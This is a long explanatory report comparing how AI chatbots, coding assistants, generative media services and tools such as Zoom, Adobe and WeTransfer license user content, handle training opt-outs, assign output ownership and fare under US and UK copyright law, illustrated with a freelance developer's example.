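A Copilot user accepts two overlapping grants. The Copilot terms let Microsoft use prompts and responses to operate and improve Copilot, which includes copying, distributing, publicly displaying and translating them. The user also agrees to the general Microsoft Services Agreement, which does use the word "licence" and gives Microsoft "a worldwide and royalty free intellectual property licence" to the extent necessary to provide and protect its services and to improve "Microsoft products and services".

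The Copilot terms prevail if they conflict with Microsoft's general terms, but it's debatable whether the two conflict. If Microsoft used the developer's draft to improve Word, she could argue that the Copilot terms allow the company to improve only Copilot. Microsoft could argue that both grants apply and that the general one covers Word. Her argument seems stronger, because a special rule for Copilot would have little point if the broader rule still applied in full.

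Microsoft says it can use people's content without paying, asking or telling them. It adds that it still can't use the content however it wants, and refers readers to its Privacy Statement and Copilot's privacy settings. The limits on Microsoft's permission are therefore partly outside the clause that grants it, whereas Google lists its purposes in the clause itself.

Copilot's present wording is narrower than earlier versions. Under Microsoft's *Bing Conversational Experiences and Image Creator Terms*, users gave permission to Microsoft, its affiliates and "third party partners". Office Watch's *Copilot's legal trap or what you're giving to Microsoft* quoted a later Copilot clause that kept those recipients and allowed use "in connection with the operation of its businesses", which could cover nearly anything Microsoft does. In October 2025 Microsoft replaced "third party partners" with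 people "who work on our behalf" and narrowed the reference to its businesses to Copilot alone.

Some of the remaining rules suit the developer badly. Microsoft allows people to use Copilot only for their "own personal use", so she would break the terms by using it to revise a client's contract. The company also warns users that people may process what they share, and advises them not to share anything they don't want Microsoft to review. If she closes her Microsoft account, the company will delete her content "or will otherwise disassociate it" from her. A contract that Microsoft disassociated from her but did not delete would still contain the client's name and bank details.

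### Training and the limits of opting out

All four companies train models on consumers' conversations unless the user objects. OpenAI and Anthropic state this in their terms, and OpenAI warns that opting out may make its services less useful for a particular task. According to a draft review of AI tools by the Apache Software Foundation (2026), which hosts many open-source software projects, Google may train models on signed-in Gemini chats, sometimes after a person has reviewed them, unless the user turns off a setting called Gemini Apps Activity. Paying subscribers also have to turn it off. Pandit and colleagues recorded that Microsoft trains on Copilot conversations but lets users opt out.

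As with Grok, opting out of training leaves the other purposes in place. The developer who opts out at OpenAI still allows the company to keep her draft while it runs the service, and to use it for enforcement and safety. She may also still allow some product development that involves no training, because OpenAI words the opt-out as a choice only about "our models".

Anthropic makes two exceptions to the opt-out. Under one, it will still train on conversations that it flags for safety review, to detect harmful content, enforce its policies or advance safety research. A draft contract would rarely be flagged, but the work of a security consultant who tests systems for weaknesses might be. Users can control this exception only by keeping such material out of their chats.

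The second exception applies when the developer gives one of Claude's answers a thumbs up or thumbs down. Anthropic then stores the related conversation as part of her feedback and may use that feedback "however we choose". On a literal reading, a single rating removes the purpose limit from the whole conversation, which could include the draft she pasted into it. A court might read the clause more narrowly, since feedback ordinarily means an opinion about the product, and a user who taps an icon is unlikely to think she's licensing a contract. But the rating clearly overrides her opt-out from training, because the terms provide for that separately.

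OpenAI also allows itself to use feedback "without restriction" in the United States, but doesn't define feedback or mention the conversation around it. In Europe it limits that use to providing, developing and improving its services.

The longer a company keeps a chat, the more often it can train on it. According to Anthropic's *Updates to our consumer terms*, the company keeps data for five years if the user allows training and for 30 days if she doesn't. It also keeps feedback for five years. A user who changes her mind later can delete a conversation, which stops Anthropic from using it in future training.

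For the developer, the riskiest default may be in her code editor. GitHub, a Microsoft subsidiary that hosts software projects, sells a coding assistant called GitHub Copilot, which is a different product from the consumer chatbot. The Apache Software Foundation found that GitHub trains by default on the inputs and outputs of individual users, on both the free plan and the paid Pro and Pro+ plans, unless they opt out in their account settings. If she opens her employer's module with a personal account and hasn't changed the setting, she exposes her employer's code to training. The foundation gives no such warning about GitHub's business plan.

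Other makers of coding tools have different defaults. Amazon may train on content from the free tier of its assistant, Q Developer, unless the user opts out, but not on content from the paid tier. JetBrains, which makes editing software for programmers, doesn't train on inputs or outputs unless the user expressly agrees, even on its free commercial tier. An opt-in is therefore commercially possible, and OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and GitHub have chosen opt-outs, which require users to act if they object to training.

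### What training leaves behind

The clauses of OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft do not contain the word "perpetual", but the effects of a permission to train can last as long as the model does. To train on the developer's draft, a company copies it into a dataset. The training software splits the text into small pieces, has the model predict each piece from those before it, and slightly adjusts the model's *weights* to make the right prediction more likely. The weights are the billions of numbers that determine how the model answers. After repeating this over an enormous amount of text, the company can delete the dataset and keep the weights.

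At that point the model contains no separate copy of the contract that an engineer could find and delete. The only sure way to remove the contract's influence is to retrain the model without it, which costs far too much to do for one user. Researchers have developed cheaper "unlearning" methods, but it's hard to check whether these remove everything. An opt-out therefore applies to later training runs. Anthropic acknowledges this when it promises that a deleted conversation will not go into *future* training.

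A licence only has to cover copying at the time it takes place. If the developer allowed training in January and opted out in March, the copying in January remains lawful. A one-day permission would be enough to train one model. A perpetual licence also lets the company keep the file and use it again in every later training run.

A company might need continuing permission if the finished model counted as containing a copy of her text. Whether a model does contain such copies is contested, and the question matters most where a model can reproduce a passage word for word. A model is unlikely to reproduce a contract verbatim if it appears only once in the training data. The risk is higher for text that appears many times, such as a standard clause that she has pasted into hundreds of chats. European data protection law raises further questions about personal data in trained models, including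 the client's.

### Publishing a GPT or a video

Users who publish something through ChatGPT grant wider rights than those who only chat. A *custom GPT* is a version of ChatGPT that a user sets up with her own instructions and files. Suppose the developer builds one for drafting freelance contracts, uploads her template and sends a friend the link. Under OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), updated on 13 November, sharing a GPT "with others" gives OpenAI a non-exclusive, worldwide, irrevocable and royalty-free licence over it, including the uploaded content.

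This is the closest OpenAI comes to Grok's licence. OpenAI may copy, modify, distribute and promote "all or any part" of the GPT, and the clause lists no purposes. She could argue that, because the list of acts ends with making the GPT available to other users, the earlier acts should serve that aim. But nothing in the clause clearly requires this, and the Service terms override the Terms of Use where they conflict.

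People who use her GPT receive a licence too. If its answers include parts of her template, they may copy, distribute and adapt those parts, including outside OpenAI's services. A rival freelancer could ask the GPT for a contract, receive her payment clause and put it into his own template. The licence is irrevocable, so she couldn't undo this by deleting the GPT. The wording doesn't distinguish between listing a GPT publicly and sending a link to one friend, although a court might hesitate to treat them alike.

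OpenAI takes a narrower licence from people who share pictures and videos. Someone who posts a video to the feed of Sora, its video generator, gives the company the right to reproduce, modify and display it for "operating and promoting the Services". Other users may remix the video, but only within those services. OpenAI could use the video in an advertisement for Sora, but the clause would not cover licensing it to a film studio.

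Google and Microsoft also take the right to use content that people make public for promotion. Google gives the example of quoting a user's review to promote an app, and Microsoft may show publicly posted content in demonstrations. A company needs permission to show published work to its intended audience, so it's reasonable for the licence over that work to be wider. It's harder to see why OpenAI needs an irrevocable licence over a GPT that its owner has withdrawn.

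When a user connects an outside app to ChatGPT, OpenAI may send relevant parts of the user's content to the app's developer, who handles them under the developer's own terms. A user could therefore opt out of training at OpenAI and then pass a draft to a company that takes a perpetual licence over it. A similar issue arises with Claude. Anthropic's *Updates to our Privacy Policy* (2026), in force since 8 July, adds details of what the company shares with a third party when a user connects a service.

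### The same model under a business contract

Ownership terms are almost the same in the business contracts as in the consumer ones, and the main difference is in training. OpenAI's services agreement for businesses leaves inputs with the customer and assigns outputs to it in nearly the same words as the consumer terms.

| | Consumer account | Business account |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | May train on content unless the user opts out | Doesn't use content to develop or improve its services |
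| Claude | Anthropic may train on content unless the user opts out | Anthropic may not train on customers' content when they use Claude through Google's cloud |
| Gemini | Google may train on signed-in chats unless the user changes a setting | Google treats outputs on its cloud platform as the customer's data |

The Apache Software Foundation supplies the details for Claude and Gemini on Google's cloud. It also shows that a developer account doesn't always bring business protection. When programmers use Gemini's unpaid tier, Google may use their prompts and the responses to improve its products. Programmers who offer software that uses Gemini to people in the European Economic Area, Switzerland or the United Kingdom must use the paid tier.

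A person can therefore move between contracts without noticing. Anthropic's coding assistant, Claude Code, works with either a personal subscription or an API key, a code that gives a program access to the model, with each use billed. The developer's folder falls under the consumer terms and their training default with the subscription, but under the commercial terms with the key, even on the same laptop. The July 2026 privacy changes also excluded Anthropic's business plans and developer platform.

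The contracts also differ in who pays for infringement claims. OpenAI promises to indemnify API customers and organisations on its Enterprise, Edu and Healthcare plans if someone claims that an output infringes intellectual property rights. It makes exceptions, for instance where the customer altered the output or ignored safety features. Consumers get no such promise, and those who use Anthropic's or Microsoft's services must indemnify the company against claims over their own use.

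OpenAI and Google ask for an indemnity only from businesses, but that may include the developer. Google defines a consumer as someone who uses its services for personal, non-commercial purposes "outside of their trade". If she used Gemini for a client's contract, she would count as a business user and would owe Google an indemnity for claims arising from her unlawful use of it.

### Fifty-nine questions about six services

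Pandit and colleagues made the most systematic comparison of such terms so far. They archived 21 documents containing the terms for Claude, DeepSeek, Gemini, Microsoft's Copilot, Mistral's Le Chat and ChatGPT as they stood on 6 November 2025. Microsoft's were the hardest to find because the link led to a marketing page, and the researchers eventually located the Copilot terms with a web search.

They then asked 59 questions of each service, under five headings ranging from service quality to the choice of courts. Two annotators independently read each service's terms. In 57 cases one annotator reported something the other had missed or judged irrelevant, and in 29 cases they gave different answers. They resolved every disagreement with a colleague who had worked with legal terms before. Annotators who were paid to read closely often understood the same contract differently, and an ordinary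 user would be even less likely to get it right.

All six companies studied left users their rights in inputs, gave them rights in outputs, and took rights to use both for purposes beyond running the service and training, such as research, fraud prevention and analytics. All six also shared inputs and outputs with third parties, but only Mistral listed those parties in detail with their roles. Only Microsoft's terms indicated that it might use prompts and responses for advertising. Its Services Agreement promises not to target advertising with what people say in "email, chat, video calls or voicemail", but that list suggests conversations between people, so the promise may not protect a conversation with Copilot.

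Five of the six companies explicitly reserved the right to train on inputs and outputs, and an opt-out was the only control they offered. Google was the exception because of the study's design. The researchers read a privacy policy only where the company had made it part of the contract, which brought in the policies of Anthropic, DeepSeek and Microsoft but left out those of OpenAI and Google. They cite an earlier study of American privacy policies, by King, Klyman and colleagues, which found that Google's policy provided for both training and an opt-out.

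The same rule affects the finding on opt-outs. Claude was the only service recorded as still using data after a user opted out, because Anthropic had put its exceptions in its terms. The other companies may have had no exceptions, or may have described them in documents that the researchers excluded.

The study also considers the terms only from the position of a consumer in the European Union, so its findings do not carry over directly to a user in Texas, and it does not look at differences between member states. It did not examine advertising or on-screen notices, or test what the companies do with data. Grok was not among the six it covered. Anthropic, Mistral and OpenAI changed some of their documents soon afterwards, though a preliminary check suggested that the main problems remained.

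The results continue a pattern that Lilian Edwards and colleagues described in January 2025 after studying the terms and policies of 13 providers. According to Pandit and colleagues' summary of that work, the providers assigned the risks of copyright infringement, privacy breaches and illegal content to the user without conditions. Edwards and colleagues called this a "platformisation paradigm", in which AI companies present themselves as neutral intermediaries, like websites that host other people's posts. The comparison is weak for outputs, because the company's own model generates them.

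Edwards and her colleagues also asked whether competition would produce fairer terms or whether a few companies would keep imposing the clauses that suited them best. The later study supports the more pessimistic answer on liability, since all six providers used the same rule, but the companies have diverged on licences.

### The ban on training with outputs

Five of the six services in the study forbade users to train models with outputs, and only DeepSeek allowed it. OpenAI prohibits using outputs to develop models that compete with it, while Google prohibits using AI-generated content from its services to develop any machine learning model. If the developer labelled a thousand emails with Gemini and trained a small spam filter for herself on the labels, she would break Google's rule. If she used ChatGPT instead, OpenAI would have to argue that her filter competed with it.

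Pandit and colleagues consider the ban unfair. They argue that users bear all the liability for outputs yet may not use them freely, even for a hobby that does the provider no economic harm. They accept that a company has reason to stop rivals from using its model's answers to copy the model. OpenAI's narrower wording fits that reason better than Google's, and shows that a company can protect itself without banning the spam filter. The companies meanwhile train on outputs they have assigned to users, unless those users opt out.

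The ban is a promise in a contract, so it binds the person who accepted the terms but not everyone who later receives the output. The Apache Software Foundation relies on this distinction in a draft review dated August 2026, which it had not yet adopted as guidance. The foundation is considering whether contributors can put AI-generated code into its projects, and its test is whether a tool's terms restrict the output in a way that conflicts with the Open Source Definition, the standard programmers use to judge whether a licence is open source. That standard doesn't allow limits on who may use software or for what purpose.

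ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, GitHub Copilot and Grok all passed in their consumer versions. The foundation treats a provider's own use of prompts and outputs as a "data-use issue", which it notes beside the result but does not count towards it. SpaceXSI's licence over what users submit therefore had no effect on Grok's rating, because people who receive code from a Grok user are free to use it. The developer could safely publish a function that Grok wrote, but showing Grok the rest of her folder is a separate risk.

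The tools that failed did so because of conditions on the output or on how people could use the service to produce it. The free plan of Tabnine, a coding assistant, isn't meant for commercial use. Google attaches restrictions to answers from its developer service that draw on Google Search, including a ban on training with them, and the foundation found that on Google's cloud platform these restrictions also bind third parties. OpenAI similarly excludes ChatGPT's spoken replies from the rights it assigns and allows only non-commercial use of them, so a user can own the transcript of an answer but have no right to sell the recording.

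Passing the test also doesn't guarantee that the developer owns the code outright. OpenAI warns that code from its models may be subject to other people's licences, including open-source ones. Its assignment also doesn't cover similar output it gives other users. If ChatGPT reproduced part of an open-source library in her client's invoicing script, she would have to follow that library's licence.

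## Midjourney, Character.AI and Suno: licences over generated works

Midjourney (images and short videos made from written prompts), Suno (songs) and Character.AI all take a perpetual, irrevocable licence over the output their services generate. Many of their users want to publish or sell that output, whereas people who use ChatGPT or Claude usually want an answer. The value of the licence depends on whether copyright protects the output, which a contract cannot decide.

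### Midjourney: public unless the user pays

Under Midjourney's *Terms of Service* (2026), effective 27 May, users grant "a perpetual, worldwide, non-exclusive, sublicensable no-charge, royalty-free, irrevocable copyright license" over everything they input and every image they generate. Midjourney may copy, adapt, display and distribute this material and let others do the same. The clause omits the phrase "for any purpose", but the effect is much the same because it doesn't limit the licence to listed purposes. The licence also survives the end of the contract "by any party, for any reason", so Midjourney, which may ban users at any time, could keep using a banned user's pictures.

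Midjourney's grant is narrower than SpaceXSI's in one respect, because it covers copyright but not faces or voices. Like SpaceXSI, Midjourney still requires users of its image editor to promise that anyone shown in an uploaded picture has agreed.

By default, anyone can see and remix what a user makes on Midjourney. Subscribers to the Pro and Mega plans can switch on Stealth mode, and Midjourney then promises its "best efforts" not to publish their images. The promise doesn't cover shared spaces such as a Discord chatroom, where everyone present can see the images. Users appear to have less control over training. Terms.Law's *Can I use Midjourney images commercially on the $10 Basic plan?* found no opt-out for users in the company's published documents.

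Midjourney tells users that they own their images "to the fullest extent possible under applicable law", with some exceptions. If a user upscales someone else's image, the original creator still owns it. Companies with revenue above $1 million a year, and their employees, own their images only on a Pro or Mega plan. Read literally, this means that a developer whose employer has revenue above $1 million wouldn't own a logo she made on the Basic plan for her own freelance business. Midjourney probably had in mind employees who make images for work, and a court might read the rule that way. The terms don't specify who would own the logo instead.

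### Character.AI: the user's words and the character's replies

Character.AI's licence "for any purpose" covers the characters users create and the characters' replies, but not what users write themselves. According to an automated assessment by Terms.Law (2026), the company may use what users submit only for "any Character.AI-related purpose".

Suppose the developer creates a character, a hard-bargaining client, so that she can practise negotiating. She owns the character as far as the company is concerned, but the company may let other users talk to him and may use him to promote its service elsewhere. Her own lines in the chat fall under the narrower grant, although the same clause lets the company pass them to "others with whom we have contractual relationships". The narrower grant would therefore clearly rule out few uses.

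Terms.Law notes that Character.AI's privacy policy allows the company to keep popular public characters running after their creators have deleted their data.

The evidence for this wording is good but second-hand. ConductAtlas withdrew its quotations of the Character.AI clauses because none of its captures contained the quoted text. Terms.Law quotes the key clause in the same words and attributes it to Character.AI's terms page, so the wording is probably genuine. The terms were still dated 27 August 2025 when ConductAtlas last captured them, in October 2026.

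Character.AI's licence is probably weakest over chats with teenagers. The service admits users from the age of 13, or 16 in Europe, and it let under-18s chat freely until November 2025. American law generally allows minors to back out of contracts, so a court might not hold a fourteen-year-old to an irrevocable grant.

### Suno: paying for the right to sell a song

Suno gives paying users more rights, but its account of those rights has shifted. At the start of 2026, its help centre told people who had made a song while subscribed that they were "considered the owner". Suno kept ownership of songs made on the free plan. Another help page, *Do I own the copyrights to songs I made?*, told users with commercial rights that they "generally are not considered the owner", because Suno had generated the song.

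Suno's new terms took effect on 3 September 2026. ConductAtlas quotes the central clause, in which Suno assigns to Pro and Premier subscribers its rights in "any Output owned by Suno". The clause therefore transfers nothing for a song in which Suno owns no rights. Terms.Law's *Suno AI Music Rights* points out that the clause doesn't name the most expensive plan, Platinum, which costs $120 a month. Free users get no assignment, although the terms no longer expressly claim that Suno owns everything those users make.

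A subscriber also needs a permitted download before she can sell a song. Suno's *An update to our downloads policy and Terms of Service* (2026) set the limits at 20 songs a month on Pro and 60 on Premier, with more available for purchase. Free users get seven downloads in total, for personal use only. The limits are low compared with the number of songs people can generate, as Pro includes 2,500 generation credits a month.

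The limits also apply to songs that users had already made. A Pro subscriber with 300 unreleased songs, made when downloads were unlimited, would need fifteen months of her allowance to release them all. Music Business Worldwide's *Suno limits Pro subscribers to 20 song downloads per month* notes that remixes, which users make from other people's songs on Suno, stay non-commercial on every plan, so they can't be sold even after they are downloaded. Suno's *Upcoming Changes FAQ* offers people who had paid for a year of unlimited downloads only instructions for cancelling. Payments are non-refundable unless Suno decides otherwise.

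The limits came out of a dispute that did not involve Suno's users. Universal, Sony and Warner, the three largest record companies, sued Suno in June 2024 for allegedly training on their recordings without permission. Warner settled in November 2025, and its announcement already included a cap on downloads. Constantin (2026) reported in *Suno launches AI music models trained on licensed Warner and BMG catalogue* that Suno launched new models on 9 September with Warner, BMG and the distributor Believe, and was retiring the old ones, as the settlement required. Suno did not disclose which recordings it had trained them on. Universal and Sony are still suing. Udio, a rival that settled with Universal, disabled downloads altogether.

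Suno limits what users may do with their songs but takes broad rights for itself. ConductAtlas' *Broad License Grant to Suno Over All Content* quotes a "perpetual, irrevocable" licence from an earlier version of the terms, and its summary of the September version describes the same grant. Terms.Law reads the current licence as letting Suno use content to operate, improve, market and monetise its products, including its AI models. The licence also covers a user's voice and likeness. Users also waive their *moral rights*, which in many countries let an author demand credit or object to a distorted version of the work.

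### The human author

American copyright protects only what a human has created. The leading case is *Thaler v. Perlmutter*, which the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. decided in March 2025. Stephen Thaler, a computer scientist, had applied to register a picture called *A Recent Entrance to Paradise* and named his own AI system, the Creativity Machine, as its sole author. The Copyright Office refused, and the court upheld the refusal.

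Judge Millett based the decision on the text of the copyright statute. The statute gives ownership to the author, and a machine can't own property. It also ties the length of copyright to the author's life, passes certain rights to the author's widow or children, and requires a signature to transfer copyright. These provisions make no sense for a machine, which the statute treats as a tool that authors use. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2026.

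Thaler also argued that he was the author because he had built and operated the machine. The court didn't consider this argument because he had given it up in the Copyright Office proceedings. The judges made clear that a person may use AI and still be an author. They left open the more common case of someone using Midjourney, where the difficulty is how much of the picture has to come from the user.

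In a January 2025 report on copyrightability, the Copyright Office concluded that, with the technology then available, prompts alone don't give a person enough control over the result to make her its author. It reasoned that a prompt conveys an idea, and the system determines how that idea is expressed. The Office illustrated this with a detailed prompt for a cat in a robe, reading a newspaper and smoking a pipe. The prompt didn't specify the cat's breed, size or pose, and it included nothing about the human hand that held the newspaper in the picture. Repeated attempts didn't change the Office's view, since the user is only generating another result by chance and choosing one she likes.

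Photographers also let a machine make the image, and courts have treated them as authors since the nineteenth century. But a photographer picks the framing, the light and the moment, and the camera records what is in front of it. Terms.Law considers typing a prompt to involve less creative direction. The comparison with photography is stronger when someone has worked on a picture for days. Jason Allen told the Copyright Office that he had used at least 624 prompts to make *Théâtre D'opéra Spatial* with Midjourney. In 2023 the Office refused to register the picture unless he gave up any claim to the parts Midjourney had generated, and he sued the following year. It's fairly settled that a single prompt creates no copyright in the picture, but a case like Allen's is still arguable.

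The Office's report is guidance and doesn't bind the courts, but the Office's view affects most disputes because American authors have to seek registration with it before they sue.

Unlike the United States, the United Kingdom protects computer-generated works that have no human author. Copyright belongs to whoever made "the arrangements necessary" for their creation. The government began consulting on abolishing the rule in December 2024, but Terms.Law still described it as current law in late November 2026 and noted that no court had tested it on modern AI music.

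### One picture made in three ways

If the developer asks Midjourney for "a lighthouse built from circuit boards at dusk" to use on her freelance website, she almost certainly owns no copyright in the resulting picture under American law. The prompt itself is probably too short for copyright, and even a long prompt that qualified would give her rights only in its text.

Midjourney's licence over this picture therefore gives the company nothing in the United States that it didn't already have. Without any licence, it could print the lighthouse on a poster, sell it to a stock-image library or train on it, and so could a rival freelancer who found it online. The statement that she owns the image "to the fullest extent possible" doesn't help her against the rival, because there is no US copyright for her to own. The licence could matter in Britain if a court decided that she had made the necessary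 arrangements and so owned the British copyright.

Suppose she then downloads the picture and uses a painting program to repaint the sky, add a keeper's cottage and draw waves along the bottom edge. She owns the copyright in what she painted, and perhaps in how she arranged the elements, but not in the tower that Midjourney generated. A competitor could cut out the tower and use it, but couldn't copy her cottage.

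Midjourney's perpetual licence covers what a user puts into the service and what she produces "through the Service". If she generates an image of a lighthouse, paints over it on her own laptop and never uploads the result, the licence covers only the original image. If she uploads the finished version to extend its edges, or posts it in Midjourney's Discord server, the licence covers her painting too.

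She could also make her changes in Midjourney's own editor, by selecting an area and describing what should replace it. The Copyright Office accepts that such tools can give a user more control than a prompt does, and decides case by case whether the result is original enough for copyright. Midjourney has a licence from the start to whatever she owns in that version.

The licence is worth most to Midjourney if she starts with a drawing of her own. Suppose she draws the lighthouse in ink, with every circuit board in place, then uploads the drawing and asks Midjourney to colour it. She already owns the copyright in the drawing, and she keeps it wherever her lines remain visible in the coloured version. The Copyright Office registered a picture on this basis in 2023, after the artist Kris Kashtanova ran a hand drawing through an image generator. The registration covered the parts of the drawing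 still visible in the result.

Without a licence, Midjourney could reuse little more than the colours and textures its model had added. It could not publish the picture, adapt it or offer it to other users, though AI companies argue that American law lets them train on such works without permission. The licence lets Midjourney do all of this indefinitely and allow others to do the same. If a client later wants to buy the lighthouse as an exclusive logo, she can sell him the copyright but can't revoke Midjourney's licence. Unless she has paid for Stealth mode, other Midjourney users may already have remixed the picture.

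### Promises that don't depend on copyright

The first lighthouse shows a weakness in narrow licences as well as broad ones. A licence limited to certain purposes protects a user because any other use would infringe her copyright. If she has no copyright in the material, the company can use it for other purposes without infringing her rights, however few purposes the licence lists.

This affects the outputs of the more restrained companies too. Suppose ChatGPT writes a poem for the developer from a one-line request, and OpenAI prints it in an advertisement, a use its list of purposes doesn't naturally cover. Although OpenAI has assigned her any rights it had in the poem, she can't sue for infringement. She would have to argue that by listing some purposes, OpenAI implicitly promised not to use the poem for others. The argument is reasonable, since the list would otherwise mean little for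 outputs, but a court could also read the clause as only giving permission. An express promise, like the one OpenAI gives its business customers about training, would avoid the problem.

Suno's terms restrict what users may do with their songs through *covenants*, or contractual promises. In June 2026 ClipJury (2026) quoted the terms for the free plan, under which users "covenant and agree" to use songs only for personal and non-commercial purposes. Terms.Law explains that the restrictions on commercial use in the September terms are also covenants, and that they apply even if copyright doesn't protect the song. A free user who puts an unprotected song on Spotify therefore still breaks her contract with Suno. Suno also reserves the right to watermark each file to show which plan it came from.

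Like the bans on training with outputs, these promises don't bind outsiders. If a stranger copies the song from Spotify, neither Suno nor the user could stop him without copyright. If the user did own the copyright, she could sue, but Suno generally couldn't, because it would have only a non-exclusive licence. Midjourney's community guidelines also bind only users, who may not repost each other's work without permission.

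Stealth mode is therefore the main thing that could keep Midjourney from publishing the developer's first lighthouse picture, but the protection would be modest. Midjourney promises only its best efforts and limits its liability to what she paid for the service in the previous twelve months. She would have to bring her claim within a year, before an arbitrator in Santa Clara County, California, and pay her own lawyer even if she won. But the arbitrator can also order Midjourney to take the picture down, which would probably be worth more to her than the money.

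## Zoom, Adobe and WeTransfer: clauses rewritten after protest

Zoom, Adobe and WeTransfer each narrowed their terms on user content within about two weeks of a public protest over AI training. Zoom runs video meetings, Adobe makes Photoshop and other design software, and WeTransfer, a Dutch company, sends large files, so none is mainly an AI company. The developer might use all three for one client, to discuss the contract, edit the pictures for his website and deliver the finished work.

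| | Disputed wording | Later wording | AI training on users' content under the later wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zoom, August 2023 | Perpetual licence for purposes that include AI training | Perpetual licence for five "Permitted Uses" | Excluded for calls, chats and similar content |
| Adobe, June 2024 | Licence to operate or improve its products, with machine analysis of content | Licence to operate products on the user's behalf, and a separate one for internal analysis | Excluded for generative models, except for work submitted to Adobe Stock |
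| WeTransfer, July 2025 | Perpetual licence to run and commercialise present and new services, including machine learning | Licence to operate, develop and improve the service | Not mentioned |

### Zoom, August 2023

Zoom (2023) later wrote in a blog post that it had changed its online terms in March 2023 to explain who owned the content on its platform and how the company used it. Few people paid attention until August, when the technology site Stack Diary pointed out one of the clauses. The clause gave Zoom "a perpetual, worldwide, non-exclusive, royalty-free, sublicensable, and transferable license" (The Markup, 2023) over customers' content, for purposes that included machine learning, artificial intelligence, training and testing.

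Read literally, the clause let Zoom train successive models on the developer's call with her client. Windows Central's *Zoom looks like it's going to use you to train its AI* (2023) reported no apparent way to opt out. Users and privacy advocates feared that Zoom would train its models on private conversations without the speakers' consent.

Zoom responded within a day. On Sunday 6 August its chief operating officer, Aparna Bawa, answered angry users on the programmers' forum Hacker News. According to The Record's *Zoom amends terms of service after pushback* (2023), Zoom then added a sentence promising not to train its AI models on audio, video or chat content "without your consent".

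The new sentence raised the question of whose consent counted. Constellation Research's *Zoom's customer data terms for training AI may be just the beginning* (2023) reported that customers who switched on Zoom's generative AI features would have to sign a consent form for training. Zoom told the news site Computing that switching on the features and consenting to training were separate choices. In either case the account holder decided. ISACA, an association for IT auditors, pointed out that a clinic would consent on behalf of its patients. If the developer joined a call hosted by her client, the client would decide for her.

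On 11 August Zoom dropped the exception for consent. Its terms now state that the company "does not use" audio, video, chat, screen sharing, attachments or "other communications-like Customer Content" to train its own or anyone else's AI models.

The consent form suggests that Zoom had prepared a way to train on customers' content. Zoom denied training on it without consent, and the protest was about the clause rather than any known case of training. The denial has some credibility because, as The Record noted, Zoom was under a consent order with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, that forbade it to misrepresent its privacy practices.

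Zoom kept all the adjectives in the licence but changed the purposes for which it may use content. It may now do so to provide the service, as the customer instructs, as the law requires, for safety and security, and "in accordance with our Privacy Statement". The last of these is the weak point, because Zoom may change its statements and policies "with or without notice". However, the sentence on training is in the terms themselves, so Zoom would have to change them before it could train on calls.

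That sentence doesn't cover *service generated data*, such as records of how people use the product and reports of technical faults. Zoom owns this data, so it needs no licence to train on it. Terms that Zoom (2026) filed with the British government in January 2026 were still dated 11 August 2023.

### Adobe, June 2024

The wording that caused trouble for Adobe was years old. Adobe (2018) allowed the company's automated systems to analyse customers' files "using techniques such as machine learning" and use the results to improve its services. Customers also granted a licence for "operating or improving" Adobe's products, and could revoke it by removing their files.

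Adobe revised a few paragraphs about its access to files on 17 February 2024. TechSpot (2024) judged the new terms not significantly different from the old ones. Most customers first heard of them in June, when Adobe made them accept a pop-up before they could continue working. Thacker (2024), writing for the computer graphics site CG Channel, reported that the pop-up didn't explain how or why Adobe looked at their work.

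Malwarebytes' *Adobe clarifies Terms of Service change* (2024) reports that many customers concluded Adobe was claiming unlimited access to everything they made, including work they had promised to keep secret. That worry was reasonable for anyone who had signed a non-disclosure agreement. The worry that Adobe would train AI on their work was also understandable, because Adobe sells an image generator, Firefly, and a company could plausibly describe training it on customers' pictures as "improving" its products.

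Adobe says that it has never trained Firefly on customers' content, and that it uses licensed material, such as its stock picture library, and works whose copyright has expired. Its chief strategy officer, Scott Belsky, told Axios that the company had never planned to train AI on customers' work or to take ownership of it. These claims rest on Adobe's own account. The dispute also involved a separate practice, analysing files with machine learning, which Adobe had openly reserved the right to do since at least 2018. Nobody showed that it had trained a generator on customers' files.

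Adobe issued a clarification on 6 June and, four days later, promised new terms by 18 June. It met that date, according to Axios' *Adobe codifies pledge not to train AI on customer data* (2024). The version in force since October 2025 (Adobe, 2025) divides the permission into two licences. The first lets Adobe use files on its servers "solely for the purpose of operating" its products on the customer's behalf. The second lets it analyse how customers work and what kinds of files they have, unless they opt out. Adobe doesn't scan files on the customer's own computer.

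Under these terms, Adobe may not train *generative* AI models on customers' files unless the customers submit the files to Adobe Stock, its marketplace for pictures and video. The ban doesn't cover other kinds of machine learning, such as a model that predicts which tool a customer will need next. People who try a test version of an Adobe product lose the opt-out, and Adobe's staff may look at their files.

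### WeTransfer, July 2025

WeTransfer announced its change by email. DIYPhotography's *WeTransfer New ToS Cause an Uproar* describes one received on 13 July 2025. The new clause 6.3 gave the company a perpetual, transferable and sublicensable licence to use customers' content for "operating, developing, commercializing, and improving the Service or new technologies or services". The clause mentioned machine learning models for *content moderation*, the screening of files for illegal or harmful material. WeTransfer would not have to pay customers for any use.

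WeTransfer's clause permitted much more than moderation. Machine learning models came after the word "including", so they were only one example of the permitted uses. WeTransfer could also have built an unrelated product from customers' files and sold it, or let another company do so.

Photographers, film-makers and designers send unreleased work through WeTransfer, often under non-disclosure agreements, and some threatened to boycott it. One post wrongly claimed that the company would "own anything you transfer", but customers would have kept ownership under the licence. heise online's *Wetransfer wanted to grab rights to all files* pointed to the more serious risk that customers who sent someone else's work could have been liable to its owner. Grok's users run the same risk.

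WeTransfer replied on 15 July that it did not use any form of AI to process the content people shared, according to PPC Land. In a blog post quoted by TechRadar, it said it had removed the mention of machine learning for that reason. There is no evidence to the contrary. The clause had applied to new customers since the start of July, but WeTransfer withdrew it before it was due to apply to existing customers on 8 August.

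Digital Camera World's *Is WeTransfer using your photos to train AI?* quoted the replacement clause, a royalty-free licence for "operating, developing, and improving the Service". WeTransfer had deleted the words "perpetual", "transferable", "sub-licensable" and "commercializing", and the references to machine learning and new technologies.

The shorter clause would probably still allow WeTransfer to train a moderation model on customers' files, because better moderation improves the service. Heise online noted that "improvement" is a common term that companies can interpret in many ways. Training an image generator to sell separately would be much harder to justify, because the clause now covers only "the Service". For a firmer guarantee, customers have to rely on the company's statement, whereas Zoom and Adobe put theirs in the contract.

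### Changing terms that people have already accepted

A company normally can't change a contract alone. It has to offer the new terms and the customer has to accept them, though acceptance can require very little. Zoom posts changes online, expects customers to check the page regularly and treats continued use as agreement. Adobe promises to notify people of important changes, and those who disagree must stop using its products.

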